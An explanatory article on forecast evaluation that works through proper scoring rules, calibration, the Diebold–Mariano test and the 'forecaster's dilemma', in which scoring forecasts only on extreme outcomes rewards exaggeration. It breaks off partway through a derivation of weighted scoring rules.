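# Comparing forecasts only on selected outcomes: the bias it creates and the remedies

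## How are two forecasts normally compared?

Forecast evaluation measures how well predictions agree with what later happens. Meteorologists, who call it verification, developed much of its method, and economists and risk managers use the same tools. It is usually used to decide which of two forecasts of the same thing to trust, such as two forecasts of next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's temperature. The standard procedure gives each forecast a penalty in every case, averages the penalties over a test period, and checks whether the gap between the two averages is larger than chance would produce. Public debate often departs from this procedure because people look back only at the recession, the flood or the record temperature. The resulting problem is named after *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper by Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues. Scoring forecasts only on observed extremes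 rewards exaggeration and discredits skilful forecasts.

### Forecasts and information sets

A forecast can be a single number, such as 28 °C. It can also be the probability of a yes/no event, or a probability distribution over the values a quantity might take. Statisticians usually write such a distribution as a function $F$, where $F(z)$ is the probability that the outcome is $z$ or less.

Suppose a town's summer afternoons are either hot (30 °C) or mild (20 °C), and the two are equally common in the long run. An almanac forecaster knows only the long-run record, so gives a 50% chance of a hot afternoon every day. A wind forecaster also checks the wind each morning. Afternoons are hot 80% of the time after a south wind and 20% of the time after a north wind, and the wind forecaster states those probabilities. If the town wants a single number instead, each forecaster can report the mean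 of their distribution. The almanac forecaster then always reports 25 °C, while the wind forecaster reports 28 °C after a south wind and 22 °C after a north wind.

The test period lasts ten days. Five mornings have a south wind and five have a north wind. The afternoon is hot on four of the south-wind days and one of the north-wind days, and mild on the other five days.

The two forecasters have different information sets. A forecaster's information set is everything the forecaster knows when issuing the forecast. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) includes data, expertise, theories and assumptions in it. The wind forecaster knows the morning wind, while the almanac forecaster knows nothing about the particular day. Neither knows the afternoon's temperature.

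### Four penalties

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring function does the same for a single-number forecast. In this report, lower scores are better, but part of the literature reverses the sign and treats scores as rewards, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

When a forecast is a single number $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the most common score is the squared error, $(x-y)^2$. The almanac forecaster is off by 5 degrees every day and has a mean squared error of 25. The wind forecaster is off by 2 degrees on eight days and by 8 degrees on the other two, which gives a mean squared error of (8 × 4 + 2 × 64)/10 = 16.

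The Brier score does the same for a yes/no event. If $q$ is the stated probability, and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{BS}(q,y)=(q-y)^2 .$$

Here the almanac forecaster gets 0.25 every day. The wind forecaster gets 0.04 on eight days and 0.64 on two, an average of 0.16.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the forecast density $f$ takes the place of the probability:

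$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\log f(y).$$

With natural logarithms, the almanac forecaster averages 0.69 and the wind forecaster 0.50. This score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a whole distribution:

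$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold $z$, and 0 otherwise. The expression under the integral is therefore the Brier score for the event that the outcome does not exceed $z$, and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. In the imaginary town, only thresholds between 20 and 30 °C contribute, since everyone agrees that the temperature will be in that range. The range is 10 °C wide, so the CRPS is ten times the Brier score, which gives 2.5 °C for the almanac forecaster and 1.6 °C for the wind forecaster.

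The result is in degrees because the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also give it in a second form,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12 E|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from forecast to outcome, and the second makes allowance for the spread that the forecaster admitted. When the forecast is a single number there is no spread, and the CRPS becomes the plain absolute error. A weather service can therefore compare a probability forecast with a single-number one on the same scale.

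Each of these averages covers all the cases in the test period, hot afternoons and mild ones alike, and both forecasters face the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery state that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. This matters because some seasons and places are easier to forecast than others.

### Why a score should make honesty pay

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He complained that forecasters could be tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well is often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a score that forecasters couldn't game in this way.

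Let the true probability of the event be $p$ and the stated probability $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$E\bigl[(q-Y)^2\bigr]=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the forecast. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is smallest only when the forecast equals the true probability. In Brier's own example, rain fell on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who stated 30% every time would have scored 0.42, against 0.44 for one who stated 20%. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the modern score. The modern scores are therefore 0.21 and 0.22, and the difference of 0.01 equals (0.2 − 0.3)², which matches the formula.

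Scoring rules with this property are called proper. In general terms, a rule $S$ is proper if, for every true distribution $G$ and every alternative forecast $F$,

$$E_G\,S(G,Y)\le E_G\,S(F,Y),$$

where $E_G$ is the average over outcomes that follow $G$. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $F=G$. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are strictly proper, and so is the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean. The weaker property leaves more room. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a penalty that depends only on whether the stated probability was on the right side of one half. Honesty is still a best policy under that rule, but statements of 80% and 99% earn the same penalty.

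Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference $|q-y|$ as an example. After a south wind, a forecaster who honestly reports 80% has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 under this score, while one who falsely claims certainty expects a penalty of only 0.2.

Now add a bold forecaster, who sees the same wind as the wind forecaster but states 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%. Over the ten days the mean scores are:

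| Forecaster | Squared error of the mean | Brier score | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac (50% always) | 25.0 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 2.50 °C |
| Wind (80% or 20%) | 16.0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 1.60 °C |
| Bold (99% or 1%) | 19.6 | 0.196 | 0.93 | 1.96 °C |

The wind forecaster, who states the true probabilities, comes first in every column. Second place depends on the score. The bold forecaster beats the almanac forecaster on the Brier score but does much worse on the logarithmic score, where two confident failures add a large penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. The choice of rule therefore has to suit the use of the forecast.

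The corresponding idea for single-number forecasts is consistency. The forecaster first needs to know which summary of the distribution to report, such as the mean or the median, because a number can't be called a wrong forecast until that is specified. A scoring function is consistent for a summary if reporting that summary gives the smallest expected penalty. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. After a south wind, the mean is 28 °C but the median is 30 °C, because hot afternoons are more likely. The expected squared error is 16 for reporting 28 and 20 for reporting 30, so 28 scores better. Under absolute error, 30 scores better, with an expected error of 2.0 degrees against 3.2 for 28.

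A score can distort a ranking if it rewards a different quantity from the one forecasters report. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process and reported the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. On absolute error, the pessimist beat the statistician by 0.96 to 0.97, although a constant 0.05 is clearly not the more skilful forecast. This happened because the median, not the mean, minimises expected absolute error. Had the statistician reported the median, the absolute error would have been 0.86.

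### Calibrated and ideal forecasts

Calibration is agreement between what is forecast and what then happens among cases with the same forecast. For a yes/no event the condition is

$$P(Y=1\mid q)=q .$$

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, informally describe a calibrated forecast as one that can be taken at face value. Four afternoons in five were hot both when the wind forecaster stated 80% and when the bold forecaster stated 99%, so the bold forecaster is not calibrated. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts in this way in 1950 and found that the observed frequencies were related to the stated probabilities, though the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. For whole distributions, the strongest version of the condition is that the outcomes follow $F$ among all cases with the same forecast $F$. There are also weaker versions.

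The almanac forecaster is calibrated too, because it always forecast 50% and five afternoons in ten were hot. Calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster who watches the wind from one who does not. The almanac forecaster lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecast on few outcomes. Proper scores measure calibration and sharpness together.

A forecast $F$ is ideal for its information set $\mathcal{A}$ if it equals the true distribution of the outcome $Y$ given that information, written $F=[Y\mid\mathcal{A}]$. Lerch and colleagues describe such a forecast as the best possible use of the available information. The almanac and wind forecasts are both ideal, each for a different information set. The bold forecast is not ideal, though it is based on information as good as the wind forecaster's. Every ideal forecast is calibrated.

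In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved two results about strictly proper scoring rules. First, the ideal forecast has the lowest expected score of all forecasts that use the same information. Second, adding information improves the expected score of an ideal forecast unless it leaves the forecast distribution unchanged. In the town, knowing the wind lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. The second result holds only for ideal forecasts, so a forecaster who knows more can still score worse, as the bold forecaster does against the almanac forecaster on the logarithmic score.

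### The Diebold–Mariano test

A forecast's lower average error in one test period may be luck. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, illustrates this with two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professionals (mean squared error 1.80) and one from bond prices (1.92). The survey had the lower error, but one of the two would have done so in any sample, even if they were equally good in the long run, so the survey may be "truly superior or merely lucky". The usual way to decide which is the test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

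It works on the score difference, the penalty of one forecast minus that of its rival on the same case:

$$d_t=S(F_t,y_t)-S(G_t,y_t).$$

The null hypothesis is $E[d]=0$, equal expected penalties. With $\bar d$ for the mean of $d_t$ over all $n$ cases in the test period, the statistic is

$$t_n=\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the score differences, with an allowance for correlation over time. If the null hypothesis holds and $n$ is large, $t_n$ follows a standard normal distribution, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality when $t_n$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A negative value favours $F$.

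Let $F$ be the wind forecaster and $G$ the almanac forecaster, both scored with the Brier score. On eight days $d$ is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21, and on the other two it is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The mean is −0.09 and the variance is 0.0576, so $\hat\sigma$ is 0.24 and $t_n$ is −1.19. Ten days are too few to rule out luck, even though the wind forecaster really is better. Forty days with the same proportions would be enough, since $t_n$ would be −2.37.

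That calculation treats the days as unrelated, which is reasonable for ideal forecasts one step ahead. Longer horizons overlap. A forecast issued on Monday for Wednesday and one issued on Tuesday for Thursday can both miss a front that nobody saw coming before Wednesday. For ideal forecasts $k$ steps ahead, errors can be correlated across up to $k-1$ steps, and a common estimate of the variance adds the matching terms:

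$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j .$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance of the score differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart. Suppose the town's forecasts were made two days ahead and $\hat\gamma_1$ were 0.0144, a quarter of the variance. Then $\hat\sigma^2$ rises to 0.0864, and the forty-day statistic moves from −2.37 to −1.94, just short of significance. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive correlation of this kind as typical of macroeconomic studies. Other estimators include more lags and give the distant ones less weight.

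Small samples need a further correction. The standard one multiplies the statistic by a factor that depends on sample size and forecast horizon, and takes critical values from Student's $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses it to compare machine-learning and traditional forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation. For the ten days in the town, the corrected statistic is −1.13 and the critical value is about 2.26.

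The test can be used without knowing how the forecasts were made, so they may come from surveys, markets or an undisclosed model. It assumes only that the score differences have a stable mean, variance and correlations over time, and that the correlation fades quickly enough. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, showed that as the correlation grows, the test first loses its ability to detect a better forecast and then begins to reject equal accuracy when it is true. The risk is greatest in comparisons with a naive benchmark, such as a constant 2% forecast for euro-area inflation, because the benchmark's errors persist for long periods.

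The variance must also be finite, and for financial data it may not be. Squaring the errors makes this more likely to be a problem, since a squared error can have infinite variance even when the error itself does not. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, found in simulations that when the variance is infinite, a nominal 5% test could reject a true null hypothesis up to 70% of the time, and that a larger sample did not help.

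## What happens when only the extreme outcomes are scored?

Suppose the town's newspaper checks the forecasts only after hot afternoons and calculates the Brier score for those five days alone. An alarmist who forecasts a 100% chance of heat every morning, without looking at the wind, then scores zero, the best possible Brier score. The wind forecaster scores 0.16.

On a day when the event happens, the Brier penalty for a stated probability $q$ is $(1-q)^2$, which falls as $q$ rises. Raising the stated probability therefore always improves the score on a hot afternoon. It worsens the score only on mild afternoons, which the newspaper ignores. If the newspaper counted all ten days, the alarmist would receive a penalty of 1 for the false alarm on each of the five mild days and average 0.5, twice the almanac forecaster's 0.25. The alarmist's average logarithmic score would be infinite.

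Readers would soon notice an alarmist, but smaller exaggerations are harder to spot. If the wind forecaster added ten percentage points to every forecast, stating 90% after a south wind and 30% after a north wind, the Brier score on the hot afternoons would fall from 0.16 to 0.106. Over all ten days, it would rise only from 0.16 to 0.17.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes two harms of scoring only extreme outcomes. First, forecasters who know that people will check them only after a crisis or a catastrophe have a reason to overstate its probability. Second, evaluators can misjudge even honest, calibrated forecasters, because their forecasts of extreme events seem too moderate afterwards. The second harm is easier to see with a quantity on a continuous scale, such as temperature or economic growth.

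### The perfect forecast and the extremist

Lerch and colleagues built a simulation in which each outcome $Y$ is the sum of a signal $\mu$, which a good forecaster can know in advance, and noise, which nobody can:

$$Y\mid\mu\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim N(0,\,1-\sigma^2).$$

Here $N(m,v)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The signal has variance $1-\sigma^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, so $Y$ always has mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the share of its variance that no one can forecast. They set $\sigma^2=2/3$, so even the best forecaster can account for only a third of the variance.

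They compared three forecasts:

- The perfect forecast is $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$. It is the ideal forecast for someone who knows the signal, and corresponds to the wind forecaster in the town.
- The unconditional forecast is $N(0,1)$ every time. Like the almanac forecast, it uses only the long-run record.
- The extremist forecast is $N(\mu+\tfrac52,\sigma^2)$. The extremist knows the signal too, but always adds 2.5.

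When the task calls for a single number, each forecaster reports the mean of their forecast distribution. The extremist's addition of 2.5 is very large on this scale. If $Y$ were the difference between an afternoon's temperature and the normal value, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the extremist would add 10 °C to the best available forecast every day.

Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 cases and averaged each forecast's scores twice, first over all the cases and then over only those with outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%. The second average is the forecast's restricted score.

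| Cases scored | Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1.22 |
| All | Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| All | Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 2.05 | 5.90 |
| Highest 5% | Perfect | 1.35 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Highest 5% | Unconditional | 2.04 | 4.30 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Highest 5% | Extremist | 1.16 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

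The extremist ranks last in every column when all cases are scored, with a squared error about ten times that of the perfect forecast, but ranks first in every column when only the highest 5% of outcomes are scored. The reversal occurs even though the CRPS and the logarithmic score are proper and the forecasts they evaluate are full distributions.

The extremist in this experiment knows the signal, but in a simpler example that Lerch used in a 2016 talk at the European Central Bank, neither forecaster knows anything about the individual case. The outcomes follow $N(0,1)$. Alice forecasts $N(0,1)$ every time, while Bob forecasts $N(4,1)$. Over 10,000 cases, Alice's CRPS is 0.56 and Bob's is 3.53. On the ten largest outcomes alone, Alice's is 2.70 and Bob's is 0.46. The ranking by logarithmic score also reverses. Alice scores 1.42 and Bob 9.36 over all cases, but on the ten largest outcomes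 Alice scores 6.29 and Bob 1.21.

Under the logarithmic score, Bob gets a lower penalty than Alice for every outcome above 2 because his density is higher there. Lerch and colleagues point out that if one density is higher than another everywhere above a threshold, it gets the better restricted score on cases above that threshold, whatever the true distribution is. Alice put most of her probability on ordinary values, where nearly all the outcomes fell, but this does not improve her restricted score.

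### How much exaggeration pays

The normal distribution makes it possible to work out exactly when a biased forecast will win. Consider all the cases in which the outcome turned out to be some value $y$. Among these, the single-number version of the perfect forecast, $X=\mu$, has the distribution

$$X\mid Y=y\;\sim\;N\bigl((1-\sigma^2)\,y,\;\sigma^2(1-\sigma^2)\bigr).$$

When the outcome is $y$, the perfect forecast averages $(1-\sigma^2)y$, which falls short of the outcome by $\sigma^2y$. With $\sigma^2=2/3$, it averages a third of the outcome, so when the outcome is 3 it averages 1.

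The shortfall arises because a very high outcome usually requires both a high signal and a lot of upward noise, and the forecaster could know only the signal. This is an example of regression to the mean. The perfect forecast is still calibrated, since the outcomes average 1 across all the cases in which the forecaster said 1. The forecasts look too low only when someone selects cases for their high outcomes.

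Outcomes above 1.64 average 2.06. In those cases the perfect forecast averages 0.69, which is 1.37 too low, and the extremist's forecast averages 3.19, which is 1.13 too high, so the extremist is closer on average. A graph limited to extreme outcomes can mislead in the same way. When Lerch and colleagues plotted the forecasts against the outcomes, the extremist's bias was obvious across the full range, but among outcomes above 2 it was unclear which forecast was better.

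Now let a rival add any constant $b$ to the perfect forecast. On cases above a threshold $r$, the rival's mean squared error minus that of the perfect forecast is

$$E\bigl[(X+b-Y)^2-(X-Y)^2\mid Y>r\bigr]$$
$$=b^2+2b\,E[X-Y\mid Y>r]$$
$$=b^2-2b\,\sigma^2E[Y\mid Y>r].$$

The second line expands the square, and the third puts in the average shortfall. The biased forecast wins when the result is negative, which happens whenever

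$$0<b<2\sigma^2E[Y\mid Y>r].$$

For $\sigma^2=2/3$ and $r=1.64$, the upper limit is 2 × 2/3 × 2.06, or about 2.75, just above the extremist's bias of 2.5. The same limit holds for the logarithmic score. The perfect and biased distributions have the same variance, so the difference in their logarithmic scores is the difference in their squared errors divided by $2\sigma^2$.

The extremist would have done best on the highest 5% of outcomes with a bias of about 1.37, half the upper limit, which exactly cancels the average shortfall. This would cut the expected squared error on those outcomes from 2.17 to 0.28. (The simulation gave 2.12 rather than 2.17 for the perfect forecast because the sample was finite.) Over all cases, a constant bias of $b$ adds $b^2$ to the expected squared error, so this one would nearly quadruple it.

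Small biases add little to the overall error by comparison. Adding 0.1 to every forecast raises the squared error on all cases by 0.01 and lowers it on the highest 5% by 0.26, because the increase grows with the square of the bias, while the reduction, for small biases, grows in proportion to it.

A forecaster could also ignore the signal and forecast 2.06 every time, much as a probability forecaster could state a 100% chance of heat every morning. On the highest 5% of outcomes, this constant forecast has an expected squared error of 0.14, lower than any of the forecasts above. On all cases, its expected squared error is 5.2, compared with 1 for always forecasting 0.

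### Does the problem need an unpredictable system?

Lerch and colleagues repeated the simulation with different amounts of noise. The extremist scored best on the highest 5% of outcomes whenever $\sigma$ was large enough. When $\sigma$ was small, the restricted CRPS and logarithmic score gave the same rankings as the ordinary ones. They concluded that the dilemma "is tied to stochastic systems with moderate to low signal-to-noise ratios", meaning systems that are hard to predict. Garratt (2016) interpreted the simulations the same way in a *Discussion* of the paper.

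The conclusion is right for the extremist, but it depends on keeping the bias at 2.5. With the threshold at 1.64, a bias that large beats the perfect forecast on squared error only if $\sigma^2$ is above 2.5/(2 × 2.06), or about 0.61. But whenever there is any noise, the upper limit on a winning bias is positive, so some smaller exaggeration beats the perfect forecast. The table gives expected squared errors on cases above 1.64, calculated from the formulas above.

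| Noise share $\sigma^2$ | Upper limit on a winning bias | Perfect forecast | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.71 | 3.63 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 0.67 | 2.75 | 2.17 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 0.50 | 2.06 | 1.34 | 0.97 | 2.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 5.35 |

In the last row, the forecaster can account for 90% of the variance. A bias of 2.5 now makes the forecasts much worse even on the selected cases. A bias of 0.2 still cuts the squared error on those cases by about a third, but raises it from 0.10 to 0.14 across all cases.

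Forecasters gain less from exaggerating when there is less noise. The largest possible reduction in squared error is $(\sigma^2E[Y\mid Y>r])^2$, which is 1.88 at a noise share of two thirds and 0.04 at a noise share of one tenth. But two good forecasts of a predictable quantity may differ in squared error by less than 0.04, and a slight upward bias in one of them could then decide the ranking.

A higher threshold also favors the extremist. If the evaluator keeps only outcomes above 3, which occur about once in 740 cases, the average outcome among them is 3.28. The extremist's bias of 2.5 then wins as soon as $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.38, instead of 0.61. The average outcome above a threshold is always higher than the threshold, so the upper limit on a winning bias keeps growing as the threshold rises. As long as there is some noise, any fixed bias wins once the selected events are rare enough.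 Exaggeration can therefore have a large advantage even when a quantity is fairly predictable in general, if the comparison covers only its rarest values.

### Judging by results, from Owen to L'Aquila

People complained about judging by results long before anyone had scoring rules. The poet John Owen wrote in a Latin epigram of 1607 that Ancus passes for wise because a bad plan turned out well, while even Cato will seem a fool if a careful plan turns out badly. Jacob Bernoulli quoted the epigram in *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713) to support a rule that we should not judge human actions by their results. His example was someone who undertakes to roll three sixes on the first throw of three dice. The chance is 1 in 216, and Bernoulli considered the attempt foolish even if it succeeded.

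Lerch and colleagues cite this passage as an early version of the dilemma and describe it as an argument about foolish predictions, but Bernoulli was writing about actions. His gambler also differs from the extremist. The gambler was lucky once, and a long series of throws would show it. But if the evaluator keeps selecting cases in the same way, collecting more extremes only makes the extremist's lead more certain.

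After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press looked for people who had seen it coming. The best known was Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University. In an ABC News profile, *The Man Who Saw It Coming*, Gomstyn (2008) reported that Roubini had predicted a severe US recession two years earlier and had earned the nickname "Dr. Doom". The IMF (2009) described him in a March profile as "becoming a household name". Lerch and colleagues collected headlines like these, and others that blamed forecasters for missing a flood in Nashville or the storm surge of Hurricane Sandy.

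Such coverage does not show that Roubini exaggerated. It starts from a crisis that happened, so we can't use it to tell an economist with unusual insight from one who predicts a crisis every year. We would also need the same economist's forecasts for ordinary years. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang had such data for professional economists, and in 2010 they reported that those who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to make worse forecasts overall.

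Lerch and colleagues also cite the trial that followed the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people in central Italy on 6 April 2009. In October 2012 a judge sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter. Lerch and colleagues say the scientists were tried for not warning the public.

According to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014), the judge convicted the seven for failing to give residents the available information, not simply for failing to predict an earthquake. They had taken part in a meeting on seismic risk the week before, after months of tremors. The scientists advised that a large earthquake was possible but unlikely, but the official told the public that there was "no danger". The judge found that the defendants had contributed to the deaths of at least 29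 people who stayed indoors because of the official's message.

An appeal court cleared the scientists in November 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from INGV, the Italian institute for geophysics and volcanology. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the highest court also upheld the conviction of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis. The appeal court had reduced his sentence to two years, suspended.

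Much of the trial concerned false reassurance, so it is a poor example of punishment for a missed forecast. The scientists' advice is a better example, because "possible but unlikely" can be an accurate description of the risk even if the earthquake then comes. Lerch and colleagues note that the best earthquake forecasts still give low probabilities, although these can be far above the usual level. Suppose a good forecast raises the probability of a large earthquake next week from 0.01% to 1%. If the earthquake happens, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98, hardly better than the 0.9998 for a forecast of 0.01%, while someone who announces an earthquake every week gets a perfect score of zero.

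### The name

Lerch and colleagues first used the name "forecaster's dilemma" in this sense in a 2015 conference abstract that illustrated the problem with wind speeds over Germany. Their full paper appeared as a preprint that December and in the journal *Statistical Science* in February 2017, which is why later authors usually date the name to 2017. The idea for the work came from a meeting at the University of Washington, where Jeff Baars presented a meteorological case.

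Researchers still select cases by outcome. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two studies, one from 2024 and one from 2026, that evaluated forecasts only when an extreme event occurred. It calls the approach intuitive but criticises it for not penalising forecasts of extremes that do not occur.

The phrase "forecaster's dilemma" also has an older, unrelated meaning in marketing. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* (Ehrman and Shugan, 1995) studies forecasts that determine whether they are ever tested. If a forecaster predicts low sales for a new product, the company may not launch it, and nobody finds out what the sales would have been. Unbiased forecasts then tend to look too optimistic, because often only the optimistic ones lead to a launch. In the later sense, the evaluator selects cases with high outcomes, which makes the best forecasts look too low.

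## Why does selecting cases by outcome favour the wrong forecast?

The extremist wins in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, which uses normal distributions, and the same thing happens with almost any quantity that forecasters cannot predict perfectly. Two arguments explain why. The older one comes from meteorology and concerns whether an evaluator reads a forecasting record from forecast to outcome or from outcome to forecast. The other, from 2011, is a derivation of the forecast that gets the best restricted score.

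### Reading the record in two directions

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) starts from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. For the wind forecaster's ten days, this is a small table of counts.

| | Hot afternoon | Mild afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 80% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
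| Forecast 20% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An evaluator can split this table by rows or by columns. With $X$ for the forecast, $Y$ for the outcome and square brackets for a distribution, the two ways are

$$[X,Y]=[X]\,[Y\mid X],$$
$$[X,Y]=[Y]\,[X\mid Y].$$

Splitting the table by rows gives the calibration–refinement factorisation. $[X]$ is how often the forecaster issued each forecast, and $[Y\mid X]$ is the distribution of outcomes that followed each forecast. An evaluator checks calibration by reading the table this way, and the wind forecaster passes this check.

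Splitting by columns gives the likelihood–base rate factorisation. $[Y]$ is how often each outcome occurred, and $[X\mid Y]$ is how often the forecaster had stated each probability before that outcome. The wind forecaster stated 80% before four of the five hot afternoons and 20% before the other, an average of 68%. A newspaper that looks only at this column will think the forecaster too timid, because all five afternoons were hot. If it looked only at the mild column, it would find that the forecaster had given heat an average chance of 32% on afternoons that stayed mild, and would think the forecaster alarmist.

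Every calibrated forecaster has this problem. If $q$ is a calibrated probability forecast and $\bar p$ is the long-run frequency of the event, the average forecast before events that happened is

$$E[q\mid Y=1]=\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar p}.$$

When an event occurs, the average probability that a calibrated forecaster gave it is below 100%, unless the forecaster states only 0% and 100% and is always right. For rare events, the average can be far below 100%. Suppose an event occurs on 1% of days, and a calibrated forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of three percentage points. On the days when the event occurs, the forecaster will have given it an average probability of only 10%.

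The columns do show whether a forecaster gives different probabilities before hot and mild afternoons, an ability that meteorologists call discrimination. But someone who states 30% before every hot afternoon and 10% before every mild one discriminates perfectly, even though those probabilities should not be taken at face value. Lerch and colleagues credit this point to Murphy and Winkler, and add that there seems to be no general theory for judging forecasts by $[X\mid Y]$.

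### Regression to the mean

For single-number forecasts, the regression to the mean in the simulation arises whatever the distribution of the outcomes. Take a forecaster who always reports the mean of the outcome given everything they know, and group together all the days on which they knew the same things. Within each group, the outcomes average out to the forecast. If an evaluator now drops every outcome at or below a threshold $t$, the average of the remaining outcomes rises, while the forecast stays where it was. The same happens in every group that has outcomes on both sides of the threshold, so over all the selected cases

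$$E[X\mid Y>t]\le E[Y\mid Y>t].$$

The ideal forecast equals the selected outcomes on average only if the forecaster always knew in advance whether the outcome would pass the threshold. Otherwise, it is too low on average for the outcomes above the threshold. An evaluator who keeps only the lowest outcomes will find it too high.

Could a better forecaster be right on average from both directions? That would require $E[Y\mid X]=X$, so that readers can take the forecast at face value, and also $E[X\mid Y]=Y$, so that it looks right after every outcome. The first condition implies $E[XY]=E[X^2]$ and the second implies $E[XY]=E[Y^2]$. Then

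$$E[(X-Y)^2]=E[X^2]-2E[XY]+E[Y^2]=0,$$

which means that the forecast is exactly right every time. Anyone who falls short of that has to give up one of the two properties. A forecaster who raises their high forecasts until they match the observed extremes gives up the one that the forecast's users need.

Regression to the mean works in both directions in other settings too. On average, the children of very tall parents are shorter than their parents, and the parents of very tall children are shorter than their children.

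Statisticians also call this problem selection on the dependent variable. A researcher studying how $Y$ depends on $X$ can choose cases by their value of $X$, but choosing them by their value of $Y$ distorts the relationship. In a hypothetical neighbouring town, afternoon temperatures follow a normal distribution around an ideal forecast, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the evaluator keeps only afternoons above 30 °C.

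| Forecast | Chance of passing 30 °C | Average of all outcomes | Average of outcomes above 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 7% | 24.0 °C | 31.8 °C |
| 28 °C | 31% | 28.0 °C | 32.6 °C |

Over all days, a forecast 4 degrees higher means an afternoon 4 degrees hotter on average. Among the selected days the difference is only 0.8 degrees, so the forecasts seem to contain very little information. People could mainly learn from them that the day with the higher forecast was over four times as likely as the other to pass 30 °C. The evaluator cannot see this, because every selected day passed 30 °C.

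### The forecast that a weighted score rewards

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, approached the problem from the scoring rule. Suppose an evaluator thinks that some outcomes matter more than others, and multiplies a proper score $S_0$ by a weight function $w$ that depends on the outcome:

$$S(F,y)=w(y)\,S_0(F,y).$$

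This looks harmless, but it makes the score improper unless the weight is constant. If the true density is $g$, the report with the lowest expected penalty is not $g$ but

$$f^*(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c},\qquad c=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz .$$

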